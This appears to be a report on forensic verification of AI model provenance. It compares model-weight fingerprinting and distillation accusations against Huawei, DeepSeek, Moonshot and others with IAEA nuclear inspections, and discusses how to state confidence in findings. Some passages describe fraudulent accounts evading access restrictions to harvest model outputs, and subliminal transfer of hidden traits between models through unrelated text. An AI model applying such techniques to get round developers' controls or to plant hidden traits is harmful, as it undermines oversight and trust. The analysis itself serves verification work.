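The claim about the centrifuge parts helped Iran because evidence could have disproved it. Iran had named the objects that carried the uranium, described the route they took and accepted that similar objects existed elsewhere. Syria's missile claim was also specific enough to test, and the evidence went against it. The sabotage claim has never been testable, but it might become so if Iran released names, dates and the physical traces it says it has.

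A specific claim is of little use if nobody can examine the alleged source. In both 2005 and 2008, the best evidence was in a third country that had no duty to provide it. Pakistan sent parts, which made Iran's account credible. Because Israel sent only a one-line denial, the agency had to compare the Syrian particles with uranium munitions in general instead of the ones that fell on the building. If Pakistan had also refused, Iran might have been unable to prove a claim that was mostly true.

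Clearing a site doesn't always remove uranium particles. They remained after Iran altered the Kalaye workshop and after Syria levelled Dair Alzour. Iran's razing of Lavisan-Shian seems to have worked, if there was uranium there to remove. People also demolish buildings and cut up scrap for ordinary reasons, so inspectors can't treat clearing a site as proof of concealment, but they can ask whether the timing makes sense. Syria landscaped three related sites and removed large containers from them shortly after the IAEA asked for access in May 2008, and it never gave a satisfactory reason.

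Inspectors did not settle any of these disputes from particles alone. They also needed shipping papers, passports and the dealers' testimony in the first Iranian case, and operating records at Fordow. At Marivan they accepted an explanation for the uranium but remained suspicious because of photographs.

The time needed also depended mainly on cooperation. The agency took about two years to test Iran's claim about imported parts, but analyzing the decisive swipes took less than three months of that time. It seriously doubted the missile claim within eight months of visiting Dair Alzour. It then waited more than 17 years for a new government to take over and invite inspectors to see the uranium metal and the reactor's cooling system.

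## What innocent explanations can a model's traces have?

Like a state accused over uranium particles, an AI developer accused of hidden training is likely to say the trace came from somewhere else. This will often be true, because developers share text, code and whole models much more freely than states share centrifuges.

The table lists six innocent causes and the further evidence that would help to confirm or refute each:

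| Innocent cause | Trace it can leave | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-written text on the web | The model uses a rival's name or phrasing | The developer's web collection contains such pages | The trace matches a rival model released after the collection date |
| A shared public dataset | Two models know the same rare texts or repeat the same errors | Other models trained on the dataset show the same trace | The model also knows material that was never in the dataset |
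| Quotations of a rival's outputs | The model repeats a rival's answer word for word | It repeats only answers that people have published | It repeats answers that nobody has published |
| A shared tokenizer or architecture | The tokens or dimensions are identical | The weights do not match | The weights match too |
| An openly licensed parent model | The weights match another company's model | The developer named that parent in its declaration | The developer declared that it started from random weights |
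| A supplier's data | One skill shows signs of a rival's outputs | The supplier's files contain them, and its other customers' models show the same signs | The files contain nothing of the kind |

An examiner can test the web explanation. A model that learned its habits from the web should resemble the assistants that people quote most often. If it consistently resembles one that people seldom quote, the web is a less likely source.

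Some of these causes explain a trace without fully clearing the developer. A licence may allow a state's laboratory to build on a published parent model, but if the state declared that the laboratory had trained its model from scratch, the declaration is still false. A supplier may have collected answers from a rival's model without telling the developer. The developer still trained on them, and only contracts and correspondence could show whether it knew.

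### Huawei's Pangu and Alibaba's Qwen

On 30 June 2025 Huawei, the Chinese telecoms and chip company, published Pangu Pro MoE, a mixture-of-experts model with 72 billion weights. Days later a group calling itself HonestAGI claimed that Huawei had built it from Qwen2.5-14B, a smaller model that Alibaba had published. The group's paper lists six names, but zhangxinyue (2025), writing for the news site TMTPost, describes an unnamed author who claims to be a Korean student at the University of Costa Rica.

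The test in the paper, by Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025), *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*, is simple:

1. In each layer, take the four weight matrices that control attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier words.
2. Calculate the standard deviation of the weights in each matrix, which shows how widely they are spread.
3. Plot these values layer by layer to get four curves for each model, and rescale every curve to the same average and spread.
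4. Calculate the correlation between the two models' curves. If one model has fewer layers, stretch its curves to fit.

For Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B, the four correlations were 0.867, 0.928, 0.939 and 0.973, averaging 0.927. Most other pairs among twelve models fell between 0.3 and 0.7. The group also looked at models whose ancestry was already public. Nvidia's fine-tuned version of Llama 3.1 had almost the same curves as its parent, as did two fine-tuned Qwen models. The most relevant case was a mixture-of-experts model that Alibaba made by expanding one of its own small dense models. Its curves still strongly resembled the original's.

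These checks suggest that the test can recognise real descendants, but they don't show how often it would wrongly flag an unrelated model. Yoon and colleagues report no false-alarm rate. Twelve models make 66 pairs, so even if every pair had been unrelated and none had scored highly, the false-alarm rate could still be about 4.5% (3 ÷ 66). But several of the models come from the same families, and correlations within the Qwen family reached 0.9, uncomfortably close to 0.927.

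The test also discards nearly all the evidence by reducing each matrix of millions of weights to one number, which leaves only 200 numbers for a model with 50 layers. If the spread of the weights rises steadily with depth in two models, their curves will correlate almost perfectly, whether or not the models are related. Similar training settings might be enough to produce similar curves.

Pangu's tokenizer differs from Qwen's, which counts against the claim that Pangu was derived from Qwen. Yoon and colleagues guess that Huawei replaced the weights for the tokens that did not match, but they offer no evidence.

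Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab replied on 5 July. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, the lab said that Huawei had developed the model in-house and trained it from scratch on its own Ascend chips, rather than continuing to train another company's model. Yicai's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM* reports that the lab also said it had referred to other open-source code in line with the relevant standards. The HonestAGI analysis later disappeared from GitHub, where the group had posted it, but an archived copy survives.

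Shared code could explain a similar architecture and perhaps similar curves, but not a match between individual hidden units, because separately trained models start from different random weights. Both companies have published their weights, so an examiner could look for such a match using the tests that compare weights directly. A match would be strong evidence against Huawei. The absence of one would be weaker evidence in its favour, because Huawei reported training on 13 trillion tokens, which might have erased a match. Zhu and colleagues could still recognise a descendant of Llama 2 after further training, but that training used only one-seventeenth as many tokens.

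Huawei could give better evidence by letting a third party examine checkpoints from the first days of training. If the model started from random weights, the earliest checkpoint should show little of Qwen's pattern, which should then develop in later ones. If Huawei started from Qwen, the pattern would be there from the beginning.

### What DeepSeek said about OpenAI's outputs

The more common accusation is that a developer trained on a rival's outputs. In January 2025, media reports suggested that researchers at OpenAI thought DeepSeek had used outputs from OpenAI's models to train R1. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025), DeepSeek's researchers told the referees of their Nature paper that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. The researchers accepted that R1's base model, having trained on the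 web, would have taken in AI-written text.

The company's own paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), reports that the base model trained only on ordinary web pages and e-books, but that some of the pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek says it did not intentionally add any such answers during the last phase of pretraining.

This explanation is plausible and would account for an occasional phrase or habit typical of ChatGPT. But the two statements cover only pretraining and the reasoning examples. DeepSeek had also fine-tuned an earlier model, V3, on other examples, and it reused some of those for R1. Those examples could have come from several places. The *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, quotes DeepSeek as saying it also obtains datasets from outside providers under contract.

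### Evidence from account logs

The accusations of 2026 rest mostly on records of who used the American models. In a 12 February memo to a US House committee, quoted in The News' *OpenAI warns US lawmakers over DeepSeek AI threat*, OpenAI claimed that accounts linked to DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions, and that employees had written code to collect outputs for distillation. DeepSeek did not immediately comment. According to *OpenAI Alleges China's DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026), a policy brief from the American think tank FDD, OpenAI believed the practice had continued throughout the previous year.

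Eleven days later, Anthropic published *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). The company said that three Chinese developers had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 150,000 of them to DeepSeek, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 13 million to MiniMax.

Anthropic identified the developers from IP addresses, request metadata and signs of shared infrastructure. In some cases, other companies had seen the same users. The DeepSeek accounts shared payment methods and sent requests in coordinated patterns, and Anthropic traced them to particular researchers. Data from the Moonshot accounts matched the public profiles of senior staff. When Anthropic released a new model, the MiniMax accounts moved nearly half their traffic to it within 24 hours.

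This is good evidence about who asked the questions, though only Anthropic can examine the logs. The evidence for what happened to the answers is less direct. Some prompts were requests for Claude to write out its reasoning step by step or to grade answers, which a developer would want for training data. Anthropic describes no test of the models that the three companies later released, so the document does not show how much the companies gained.

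In June, Anthropic also accused Alibaba, in a letter that Reuters obtained. Chen and Zhang (2026) had received no response from Alibaba when they wrote *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* for China's state-run Global Times. They quote a Chinese expert who called the accusation an attempt to hold back China's AI industry.

### The dispute over Kimi K3

Moonshot released its model Kimi K3 in mid-July 2026. The White House's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said that Moonshot had drawn on Anthropic's Fable to develop it and had built an internal platform for distilling American models on a large scale. Wallstreetcn's *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼* reports that Randy Xia, a member of Moonshot's team, jokingly replied that this must be a world record, since Fable had come out on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, which left Moonshot 15 days to research, distil,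 train and release a frontier model.

Xia's argument is strong against the claim that K3 is mainly a copy of Fable. It is weaker against the claim that Moonshot used some Fable outputs, because a developer can pretrain a model for months and add new examples in the last few days. In *On Kimi K3*, Mowshowitz thought distillation from Claude was clearly part of the explanation for K3's abilities, but nowhere near all of it.

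China's Commerce Ministry also cited the short interval, and said that the accusations lacked evidence and that many American companies distil Chinese models. CSET's introduction to its translation, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, notes that the ministry denied the distillation while arguing that the practice was widespread in both countries. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*, reports that some researchers outside government also pointed to the lack of evidence. Even OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, would not confirm the claim at the time, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is 'Pretty Good,' Won't Confirm Distillation*.

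The NSA, CISA and FBI then made the accusation official in September with *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They name six companies and state that Moonshot extracted "significant Claude Fable 5 data" to train K3. Their entries on DeepSeek and Moonshot list the American models and skills that each company supposedly targeted, but give no measurements of the Chinese models.

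The DeepSeek entry also has a problem with dates. The agencies say DeepSeek used a list of models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But the list includes GPT-5, released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, released that September. DeepSeek had already released R1 in January 2025. The claim might be true of later versions of R1 and V3, but it can't be right as written. The Moonshot list includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI has published, so Moonshot could have run it on its own computers without an account.

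China's Commerce Ministry called the advisory groundless and said distillation is a neutral technique that developers everywhere use (Chen and Li, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, 2026). On 30 September OpenAI accused Moonshot of distillation too (Ruberry, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*, 2026). By late October Anthropic had attributed campaigns to seven Chinese developers, but the disclosures don't show how much China's AI industry overall depends on distillation, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026).

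The AI Daily Brief, a newsletter, mentions that K3 briefly called itself Claude when a user asked about the weather in New York. Training on Claude's outputs could cause this, but so could training on web pages that quote Claude, and a single conversation isn't enough to tell which did.

### Linking the logs to the model

An accuser could connect the two kinds of evidence by planning ahead. When a suspicious account sends a prompt, the company could write two answers, choose one at random to send and keep the other secret. If the account's owner never trained on the answers, its model should assign the sent answer a higher probability than the secret one in about half of all pairs. With 1,000 pairs, the expected number of such pairs would be 500, with a standard deviation of about 16, so a result of 600 would be about six standard deviations above expectation.

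This works for the same reason as the newspaper's random numbers that Zhang and colleagues accept as proof. The examiner needs only the probability that the suspect model assigns to each answer. The one remaining innocent explanation would be that someone else received the answers and published them, and the developer collected them from the web. This could happen, because Anthropic reports that resellers mix distillation traffic with ordinary customers' requests. The company could search the web for the answers it had sent and leave out any it found.

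### Traits that pass through unrelated text

An unusual trait that two models share seems to be good evidence that one learned from the other. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues discovered that a trait can pass between models through unrelated text, which they called subliminal learning. They told a teacher model to be obsessed with, say, cats, had it continue lists of numbers, and fine-tuned a student model on those numbers. As *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) recounts, the student sometimes became enthusiastic about cats.

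Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 and in a Qwen model with 7 billion weights. It appeared only when the teacher and student started from the same or closely matched weights.

Some algebra shows why the starting weights matter. Suppose both models start from the same weights and a small change Δ gives the teacher its trait. On any text, the teacher's output then differs from the student's by about JΔ, where the matrix J describes how each weight affects the output. One small training step to reduce this difference moves the student's weights in the direction JᵀJΔ, where Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns exchanged. The dot product of this step with Δ is positive if the step moves the student toward the teacher's weights and negative if it moves the student away. It equals ΔᵀJᵀJΔ, the squared length of JΔ, which can't be negative, so the student never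 moves away from the teacher's weights, whatever the text is about. The argument fails if the two models start from unrelated weights, because Δ then has no corresponding meaning in the student.

The effect may be even narrower, because the 2026 paper attributes it to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that uses less compute by training a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. The paper's experiments focus on models with published weights because OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

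If the effect occurs in practice, a developer could innocently give its model a rival's quirk and be unable to find the cause. Suppose two companies fine-tune the same Qwen model, and one publishes a set of mathematics answers that its version wrote. If the other company trains on those answers, its model might pick up the first model's quirks, and no one could see why by reading the answers. An examiner who finds a shared trait should therefore check whether the models have the same parent before concluding that one developer deliberately copied the other.

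The result also limits which traces a developer can attribute to unrelated text. Claude and K3 presumably started from different weights, so K3 would not be expected to learn the name Claude from lists of numbers. Its training text probably included an assistant calling itself Claude. Moonshot could search for that text and say where it came from.

### Naming a source that others can examine

An innocent explanation should name a source that others can examine. DeepSeek's explanation that the trace came from the web would be much stronger if the company named the web collection it used and the collection's date. Outsiders could then check whether that collection contains enough OpenAI answers to explain the trace. A developer that can't publish its data could let a neutral laboratory search it. Huawei could list the open-source code it used, so that others could train small models with it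 and see whether their curves resemble Qwen's.

The rule also applies to accusers. HonestAGI's test was weak, but the group described it fully and the weights were public, so anyone could repeat it. Nobody outside the American companies and agencies can yet repeat the analysis of the account logs.

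## How should the confidence of a forensic finding be stated?

An accused state can answer a forensic finding only if it knows what the laboratory claims and how sure the laboratory is. "The weights match" could mean that two models are certainly related, or only that they look alike to an examiner who has never measured how alike unrelated models look. Nuclear laboratories, intelligence agencies and police forensic scientists have each developed their own wording for confidence.

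### Suggestive and conclusive evidence

In the fifth nuclear forensic exercise, where laboratories compared two fuel pellets, the organisers asked for results in a Graded Decision Framework, a common set of grades that the working group had developed. *State of practice and emerging application of analytical techniques of nuclear forensic analysis* sorts the techniques by the evidence they gave for inclusion or exclusion. An inclusion puts two items in the same group, such as pellets from one production line, and an exclusion puts them in different groups. The evidence could be conclusive or suggestive, and some techniques gave neither. That amounts to five possible answers, which for the pellets would mean roughly this:

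| Answer | What a laboratory would need to see |
|---|---|
| Conclusive inclusion | Several features agree, and pellets made elsewhere would hardly ever share them all |
| Suggestive inclusion | Some features agree, but pellets made elsewhere often share them |
| Inconclusive | The features fit both explanations about equally well |
| Suggestive exclusion | The pellets differ slightly, as pellets from one line sometimes do |
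| Conclusive exclusion | The pellets differ in a way that one line could not produce |

Confidence in the comparison of the two pellets rose as the evidence improved. Both pellets averaged 1% uranium-235, so the usual isotope measurements were inconclusive. Chemical analysis found slightly less iron, chromium and nickel in one pellet, which was suggestive. Ion beams then revealed separate patches of enriched powder in one pellet, which was conclusive. Isotope averages are usually among a nuclear laboratory's best evidence, but they were inconclusive here, so a finding's grade depends on the case as well as the instrument.

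A grade can also overstate what the measurements support, and a reader who sees only the grade cannot tell. The exercise report lists hardness among the techniques that gave conclusive evidence. One laboratory measured 6.24 ± 0.32 gigapascals for one pellet and 5.79 ± 0.34 for the other. The difference is 0.45, and the combined uncertainty is about 0.47. If the ± figures are one standard deviation, measurements of two identical pellets would differ by at least that much about a third of the time. The evidence for a difference is stronger if the figures instead describe how much individual grains vary, because the averages are then more certain.

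American firearms examiners use a similar scale, and *Accuracy of comparison decisions by forensic firearms examiners* lists the evidence for each grade. Examiners first compare class characteristics, the features that every gun of one type leaves on a bullet, and then the individual scratches. If the class characteristics agree but the scratches show neither agreement nor disagreement, the comparison is inconclusive. The scale has two other inconclusive grades, one leaning towards identification and the other towards exclusion. An identification requires more agreement than marks from different tools can show. Some laboratories, including those of 7% of the study's volunteers, forbid examiners to exclude a gun because of scratches alone. Two examiners could therefore agree about every mark on the same bullets and report different grades.

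Exclusions deserve as much care as identifications. *The Overlooked Risks of Non-Validated Exclusions* (2024) argues that forensic laboratories have become very cautious about false identifications, while two major American reviews of forensic science were less strict about exclusions. A wrong exclusion in a criminal case may let one suspect go, but a verifier who wrongly excluded a hidden parent model would assure other governments that a false declaration was true.

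The IAEA's *Nuclear Security Series No. 2-G (Rev.1)*, a guide for countries investigating smuggled material, separates confidence in a measurement from confidence in its interpretation. Confidence in a measurement comes from tested methods, certified reference materials and competent staff. Confidence in an interpretation comes from stating the uncertainties, comparing the sample with known materials, and considering other explanations. An early report should list its main assumptions and every alternative that is still credible. The final report should also identify any data that do not fit and explain why the investigators gave them less weight. The Australian investigators who traced the uranium in the Vegemite jar did this when they published a production date that fit poorly with their conclusion.

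### What the IAEA's phrases commit it to

IAEA inspectors report to governments in prose, and a few phrases recur in the Iranian and Syrian cases:

| Phrase | An explanation it described | What it commits the agency to | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent with | Uranium conversion at Varamin | The results do not contradict the explanation | Whether other explanations fit equally well |
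| Not inconsistent with | An accidental overshoot at Fordow | Inspectors have found no contradiction | Whether the explanation is true |
| Tend, on balance, to support | Contaminated imports into Iran | The evidence favours the explanation | By how much |
| Low probability | Uranium from Israeli missiles | The explanation is unlikely | How unlikely |
| Very likely | A reactor at Dair Alzour | The explanation is much more probable than not | How large the remaining doubt is |
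| Not technically credible | Iran's accounts of three undeclared places | The explanation fails on technical grounds | What happened instead |

The IAEA has published no numerical meaning for any of these terms. An American official might take "very likely" to mean 80 to 95%, because American intelligence agencies define it that way.

"Consistent with" is the weakest phrase in the table and the easiest to read too much into. A particle of uranium enriched to 4% is consistent with a secret enrichment plant, but also with a power station, a fuel factory or a contaminated second-hand pump. The phrase means only that an explanation could have produced the result. It does not indicate how often other explanations would produce the same result.

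In February 2025 the IAEA sensibly used weaker words for inferences further from the laboratory. It wrote that its work had "proven" that nuclear material had been present at three undeclared places in Iran, but used "assesses" for what it thought Iran had done there and "indications" for the movement of containers from Varamin to Turquzabad. Even the "proven" finding is narrower than it seems, because a few particles on a contaminated machine would also be nuclear material.

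Readers can also mistake a procedural phrase for a verdict. In January 2022 the IAEA told Iran that the issue of Lavisan-Shian was "no longer outstanding at that stage". The agency still assessed that someone there had drilled a disc of undeclared uranium metal and processed the flakes chemically, but it saw little chance of learning more after Iran had levelled the site. When it stopped pursuing Marivan the following year, it also kept its assessment of that site.

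Phrases such as "low probability" work best when the reasons come with them. The IAEA gave its three technical grounds for that phrase in the same sentence, and Syria could have challenged any of them. The IAEA's February 2006 report on Iran's imported centrifuge parts is also a good model, because it includes a result that did not help Iran. Inspectors swiped a place where the dealers supposedly stored the parts and found no nuclear material. The agency suggested that the parts had mostly stayed in their original packing and that new owners had since renovated the building. It still found that the evidence, on balance, favoured Iran's account, but said that a definitive conclusion about all the contamination would be difficult.

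### Probability and confidence as separate statements

American intelligence agencies have tried to fix the meaning of such words. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive better known as ICD 203, comes from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the agencies. It gives analysts two interchangeable sets of terms:

| Term | Alternative | Probability |
|---|---|---|
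| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

The directive distinguishes probability, which is about the event, from confidence, which is about the analyst's grounds for the estimate, such as the amount and quality of the sources. Anyone can say with high confidence that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads. Someone who knows nothing about two boxers might also give each a 50% chance of winning, but with low confidence, because one look at their records could change the figure to 90%. The directive bars analysts from putting a "confidence level" in the same sentence as a probability, since readers tend to merge the two.

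The separation has worked badly in practice, according to a research paper from the National Intelligence University, completed in 2019 and released in 2024. ICD 203 never defined high, moderate and low confidence. Every agency gave the most weight to the quality of the sources, but some also counted the number of assumptions, the difficulty of the question or the risk of deception. Analysts seemed to default to "moderate", and senior officials complained that they couldn't tell what the levels meant.

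The paper also argues that likelihood and confidence are not fully separable. An analyst can sensibly say with moderate confidence that Sylvania will probably invade Freedonia tomorrow, but not with low confidence that it will almost certainly invade, because weak grounds cannot support near-certainty. The paper leaves open whether the agencies should improve the confidence levels, replace them or leave them alone.

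Forensic laboratories should define confidence levels by facts that a reader can check. If a laboratory writes "low confidence, because we have not seen the weights" instead of only "low confidence", the accused party knows what evidence would change the finding. ODNI similarly asks analysts to name the indicators that would alter their judgement.

### Likelihood ratios

Many forensic scientists would prefer that experts gave no opinion on whether two items share a source. *Are Inconclusive Decisions in Forensic Science as Deficient as They Are Said* describes the main criticism of scales that run from identification to exclusion, which is that an expert who reports an identification has answered the court's question using their own assumptions about the rest of the case. Critics want experts to report the value of their findings instead.

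A likelihood ratio does this, and the decision-maker combines it with everything else known about the case:

odds after the finding = odds before the finding × likelihood ratio

The odds that a declaration is false are the probability that it is false divided by the probability that it is true. If a government thinks there is a 20% chance that a declaration is false, the odds are 0.2 ÷ 0.8, or 0.25. A finding that is 12 times as probable if the declaration is false as if it is true multiplies those odds by 12, raising them to 3, which is a probability of 75%.

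The division of labour suits safeguards because analysts who see only coded labels have no sound basis for a starting probability, but the State Evaluation Group can supply one.

The expert's comparison must include the relevant innocent explanations, such as laboratory contamination. If nobody ever enriched uranium near a site, a cloth wiped there is extremely unlikely to pick up uranium enriched to 90%. But if the laboratory contaminates one clean cloth in 200 with such uranium, the finding has a probability of at least 1 in 200 even in an innocent country, so the likelihood ratio for that single cloth cannot exceed 200. A more precise mass spectrometer would not raise this limit.

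Two experts at NIST think the method can mislead juries. Lab Manager's *NIST Urges Caution in Use of Courtroom Evidence Presentation Method* reports their concern that an examiner's personal preferences may enter the ratio. In the earlier membership inference example, a text's score of −2.46 was 6.5 times as probable if the model had trained on the text as if it had not, assuming that scores in each group had a standard deviation of 0.02. With only ten reference models in each group, an examiner's estimate of that spread is uncertain by about a quarter, so 0.015 and 0.025 would both be reasonable. The ratio would be 28 with a spread of 0.015 and 3.3 with 0.025. An examiner who reports only "6.5" hides this uncertainty, and one who wants a higher or lower ratio can choose the spread that gives it.

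Supporters can reply that an examiner who reports "suggestive" makes the same choices without showing them. That seems right, but the examiner should then report the range from 3.3 to 28 and the assumptions behind it.

Some experts go beyond an identification and declare an alternative impossible. Kotsoglou and Biedermann (2026) criticise a clause on such claims in an international forensic standard. They argue that scientific conclusions are general while a court must decide about one past event, so experts who decide which alternatives are impossible take over part of the court's work. Cole and Biedermann's *How Can a Forensic Result Be a "Decision"?* traces a related change of vocabulary among American forensic scientists, who used to report "facts" or "opinions" and since 2009 have increasingly reported "decisions".

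### Words or numbers

People who prefer words to numbers have a good argument when events are rare. Nobody has records of how often an air force puts natural uranium in its missiles, so a figure of 3% for the Syrian claim would have been a guess that looked like a measurement. The National Intelligence University paper mentions critics who think confidence levels also give a false sense of precision.

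When a report states its confidence in words, writers and readers can agree on a phrase while disagreeing about how likely the finding is. In 1951 American analysts wrote that a Soviet-led attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who later ran the CIA's estimates office, asked the colleagues who had approved the wording what odds they had meant. Their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

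Numerical confidence levels can also be checked, unlike phrases such as "consistent with", which don't specify how often a finding should prove correct. If a laboratory assigns 80% confidence to each of a hundred findings and only 50 prove correct, it is overconfident.

In January 1976, according to a CIA history of the experiment, the US Defense Intelligence Agency began printing percentages for its judgements in two of its main product lines. It also used letters to grade confidence in the sources. The agency ended the trial, though some later reports still gave chances out of ten.

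ODNI's probability bands are a reasonable compromise for judgements about single events. "80 to 95%" is no more precise than "very likely", but it is much harder to misread. But the bands are too coarse for forensic tests, because the lowest one stops at 1%, and a 1% false-match rate is far too high for a search through a million models.

Laboratories should use numbers for measurements, such as false-alarm rates, and terms with defined meanings for judgements. For example, a report can state that a test flagged none of 300 unrelated models and that the file is "very unlikely" to be forged. Readers can then tell which findings were measured and which are the laboratory's judgement.

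### What it means when a test flags a model

Suppose 2% of released models hide undeclared training. A test catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the others. Both error rates look low, and a newspaper might call the test 95% accurate.

Out of 10,000 models, 200 had undeclared training and 9,800 did not. The test flags 180 of the 200 and 490 of the 9,800. Only 180 of the 670 flagged models had undeclared training, so the probability that a flagged model did is about 27%.

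The likelihood ratio gives the same answer. A flag is 0.90 ÷ 0.05, or 18, times as probable for a guilty model as for an innocent one. The starting odds are 0.02 ÷ 0.98, or 0.0204. Multiplying them by 18 gives odds of 0.367, which is a probability of 27%.

A clean result is more informative here. The test clears 20 guilty models and 9,310 innocent ones, so the probability of guilt falls from 2% to 0.2%.

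A second test of the same quality, independent of the first, would flag 162 of the 180 guilty models and about 24.5 of the 490 innocent ones. A model that both tests flagged would be guilty with a probability of about 87%. The starting probability matters as much as the tests do:

| Probability of guilt before testing | After one flag | After two independent flags |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.8% | 24% |
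| 2% | 27% | 87% |
| 20% | 82% | 98.8% |

The last row might apply after an intelligence tip. But if the examiners chose the model because of the tip, the 20% already includes it, and they must not count it again as evidence.

### Why two tests on the same weights are rarely independent

The 87% figure is based on the assumption that an innocent model wrongly flagged by one test is no more likely than any other innocent model to be wrongly flagged by the next. That is rarely true when both tests examine the same weights, because whatever causes a false positive on one test may also cause one on the other. An innocent developer might have used a popular dataset, a common training schedule or a supplier's examples, all of which affect the whole model.

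If 4% of innocent models share such a feature and it always triggers both tests, the rest of each test's 5% false-alarm rate comes from unrelated accidents, which hardly ever coincide. Both tests would then flag about 393 innocent models instead of 24.5. Even if both tests still flag 162 guilty models, a model with two flags has only a 29% chance of being guilty, and the second test has added almost nothing.

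At the cut-off that Tang and colleagues used, three of the methods that compare activations wrongly flagged most unrelated pairs, largely because trained models resemble one another. Agreement between those three would therefore have been little evidence that two models were related. In the Pangu dispute, all four of the accusers' correlations came from the same layers of the same two models, so a similar training schedule could have raised all four.

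Repeating a test adds even less, because a fixed program should give the same result on every copy of a model file. Repetition can only reveal a computing error.

Organisers of a blind test could measure the dependence with little effort by running both tests on the same innocent models. Out of 300 such models, they should expect fewer than one to be flagged by both tests if the tests are independent, and about 12 under the assumptions above.

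Evidence from outside the weights is usually more independent. Training on a popular dataset can make an innocent developer's model look suspicious, but it wouldn't explain chip-hours missing from a data centre's register or thousands of fake accounts at a rival company. Even so, someone trying to frame a developer might have forged more than one kind of record.

### Moving the threshold

Most tests produce a score, and the examiner decides how high it must be before the model counts as flagged. If the scores of guilty and innocent models follow bell curves of equal width, the test in the example could also run at these settings, again with 2% of models guilty:

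| Innocent models flagged | Guilty models flagged | Probability that a flagged model is guilty |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90% | 27% |
| 1% | 73% | 60% |
| 0.1% | 43% | 90% |

A stricter threshold makes each accusation more reliable but misses more guilty models. An examiner might therefore use two thresholds, as *How to make better forensic decisions* describes, and call any score between them inconclusive. Suppose the laboratory accuses a model only if it scores above the 0.1% threshold, and clears it only if its score is so low that just 1% of guilty models score lower. These two thresholds would leave 56% of guilty models and 27% of innocent ones unresolved.

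If the laboratory counted only its definite answers, its error rates would look excellent, with about one in 700 wrong among innocent models. *Inconclusive decisions and error rates in forensic science* objects to judging scales that allow an inconclusive answer by false-positive and false-negative rates alone, because those rates were designed for methods with two possible answers. A laboratory should also publish how often it calls guilty and innocent models inconclusive. Some researchers would go further and forbid inconclusive answers when the evidence is good enough for a decision, so that examiners can't use them to avoid hard cases.

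### One imaginary model, three findings

Suppose a state declares a model called Larch and says its laboratory trained Larch from random weights. Verifiers suspect that the training started from Alder, a model that a foreign company had published a year earlier. Before testing begins, they agree that the question is whether Larch's training started from the weights of either Alder or a model descended from it.

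The laboratory reports after one day, one week and two months, as in the nuclear exercises. Its first finding has low confidence:

> Larch chose the same next token as Alder on 50% of 3,000 prompts. The closest of 40 unrelated models agreed with Larch on 45%. This favours descent from Alder over independent training, but training on Alder's answers could produce the same resemblance. Our confidence is low because we have tested only Larch's answers, have not seen the weights, and have measured nothing that distinguishes descent from training on Alder's answers.

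The second has moderate confidence:

> We compared two of Larch's 48 layers with Alder's, using a file that a former employee supplied. In both layers, the hidden units match Alder's by position far more often than they would by chance. If the file is genuine, Larch and Alder share inherited weights, and training on Alder's answers cannot explain the match. Larch may derive from Alder, or both may descend from an older model. Our confidence is moderate because we cannot confirm that the file came from Larch, and somebody could have made it from Alder.

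The third has high confidence:

> We have high confidence that Larch descends from Alder. Inspectors copied Larch's complete weights from the server that runs it, and all 48 layers match Alder's. Three laboratories obtained this result from identical copies, and the test flagged none of 300 unrelated models. Alder's developer showed us early checkpoints in which Alder's pattern develops from random weights, so an older shared parent is very unlikely. Larch's tokenizer differs from Alder's, which does not fit descent, but we gave this little weight because a developer can replace a tokenizer. We cannot tell how much compute Larch's further training took, what text its developer used, or whether the official who signed the declaration knew of the descent. This finding does not cover any other model.

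The statistical evidence in the second finding is already overwhelming, but the source of the file limits what an evaluator can infer from it. If there is a 10% chance that somebody would have forged such a file were Larch innocent, the likelihood ratio can't exceed 10, however closely the layers match. A 2% prior probability that the declaration is false would then rise to at most 17%. Inspectors could raise that limit by making their own copy, but not by improving the statistics.

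None of the three findings gives a probability that the state lied. The laboratory doesn't know what intelligence agencies have learned about the state, or how often such declarations are false, so estimating that probability is the evaluators' job. The state should receive the method, the list of unrelated models and the comparison before anyone publishes the third finding. Otherwise it could fairly complain, as Iran did about Turquzabad, that nobody had shown it the evidence for an alleged match.

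### Who decides how much doubt is acceptable

A 27% probability of guilt might be enough to ask a developer for its training records, but it would be a poor reason for sanctions. Some governments would hesitate to impose sanctions even at 87%. The right threshold depends on how much harm a false accusation would do compared with a missed violation, which can't be determined from the probability alone.

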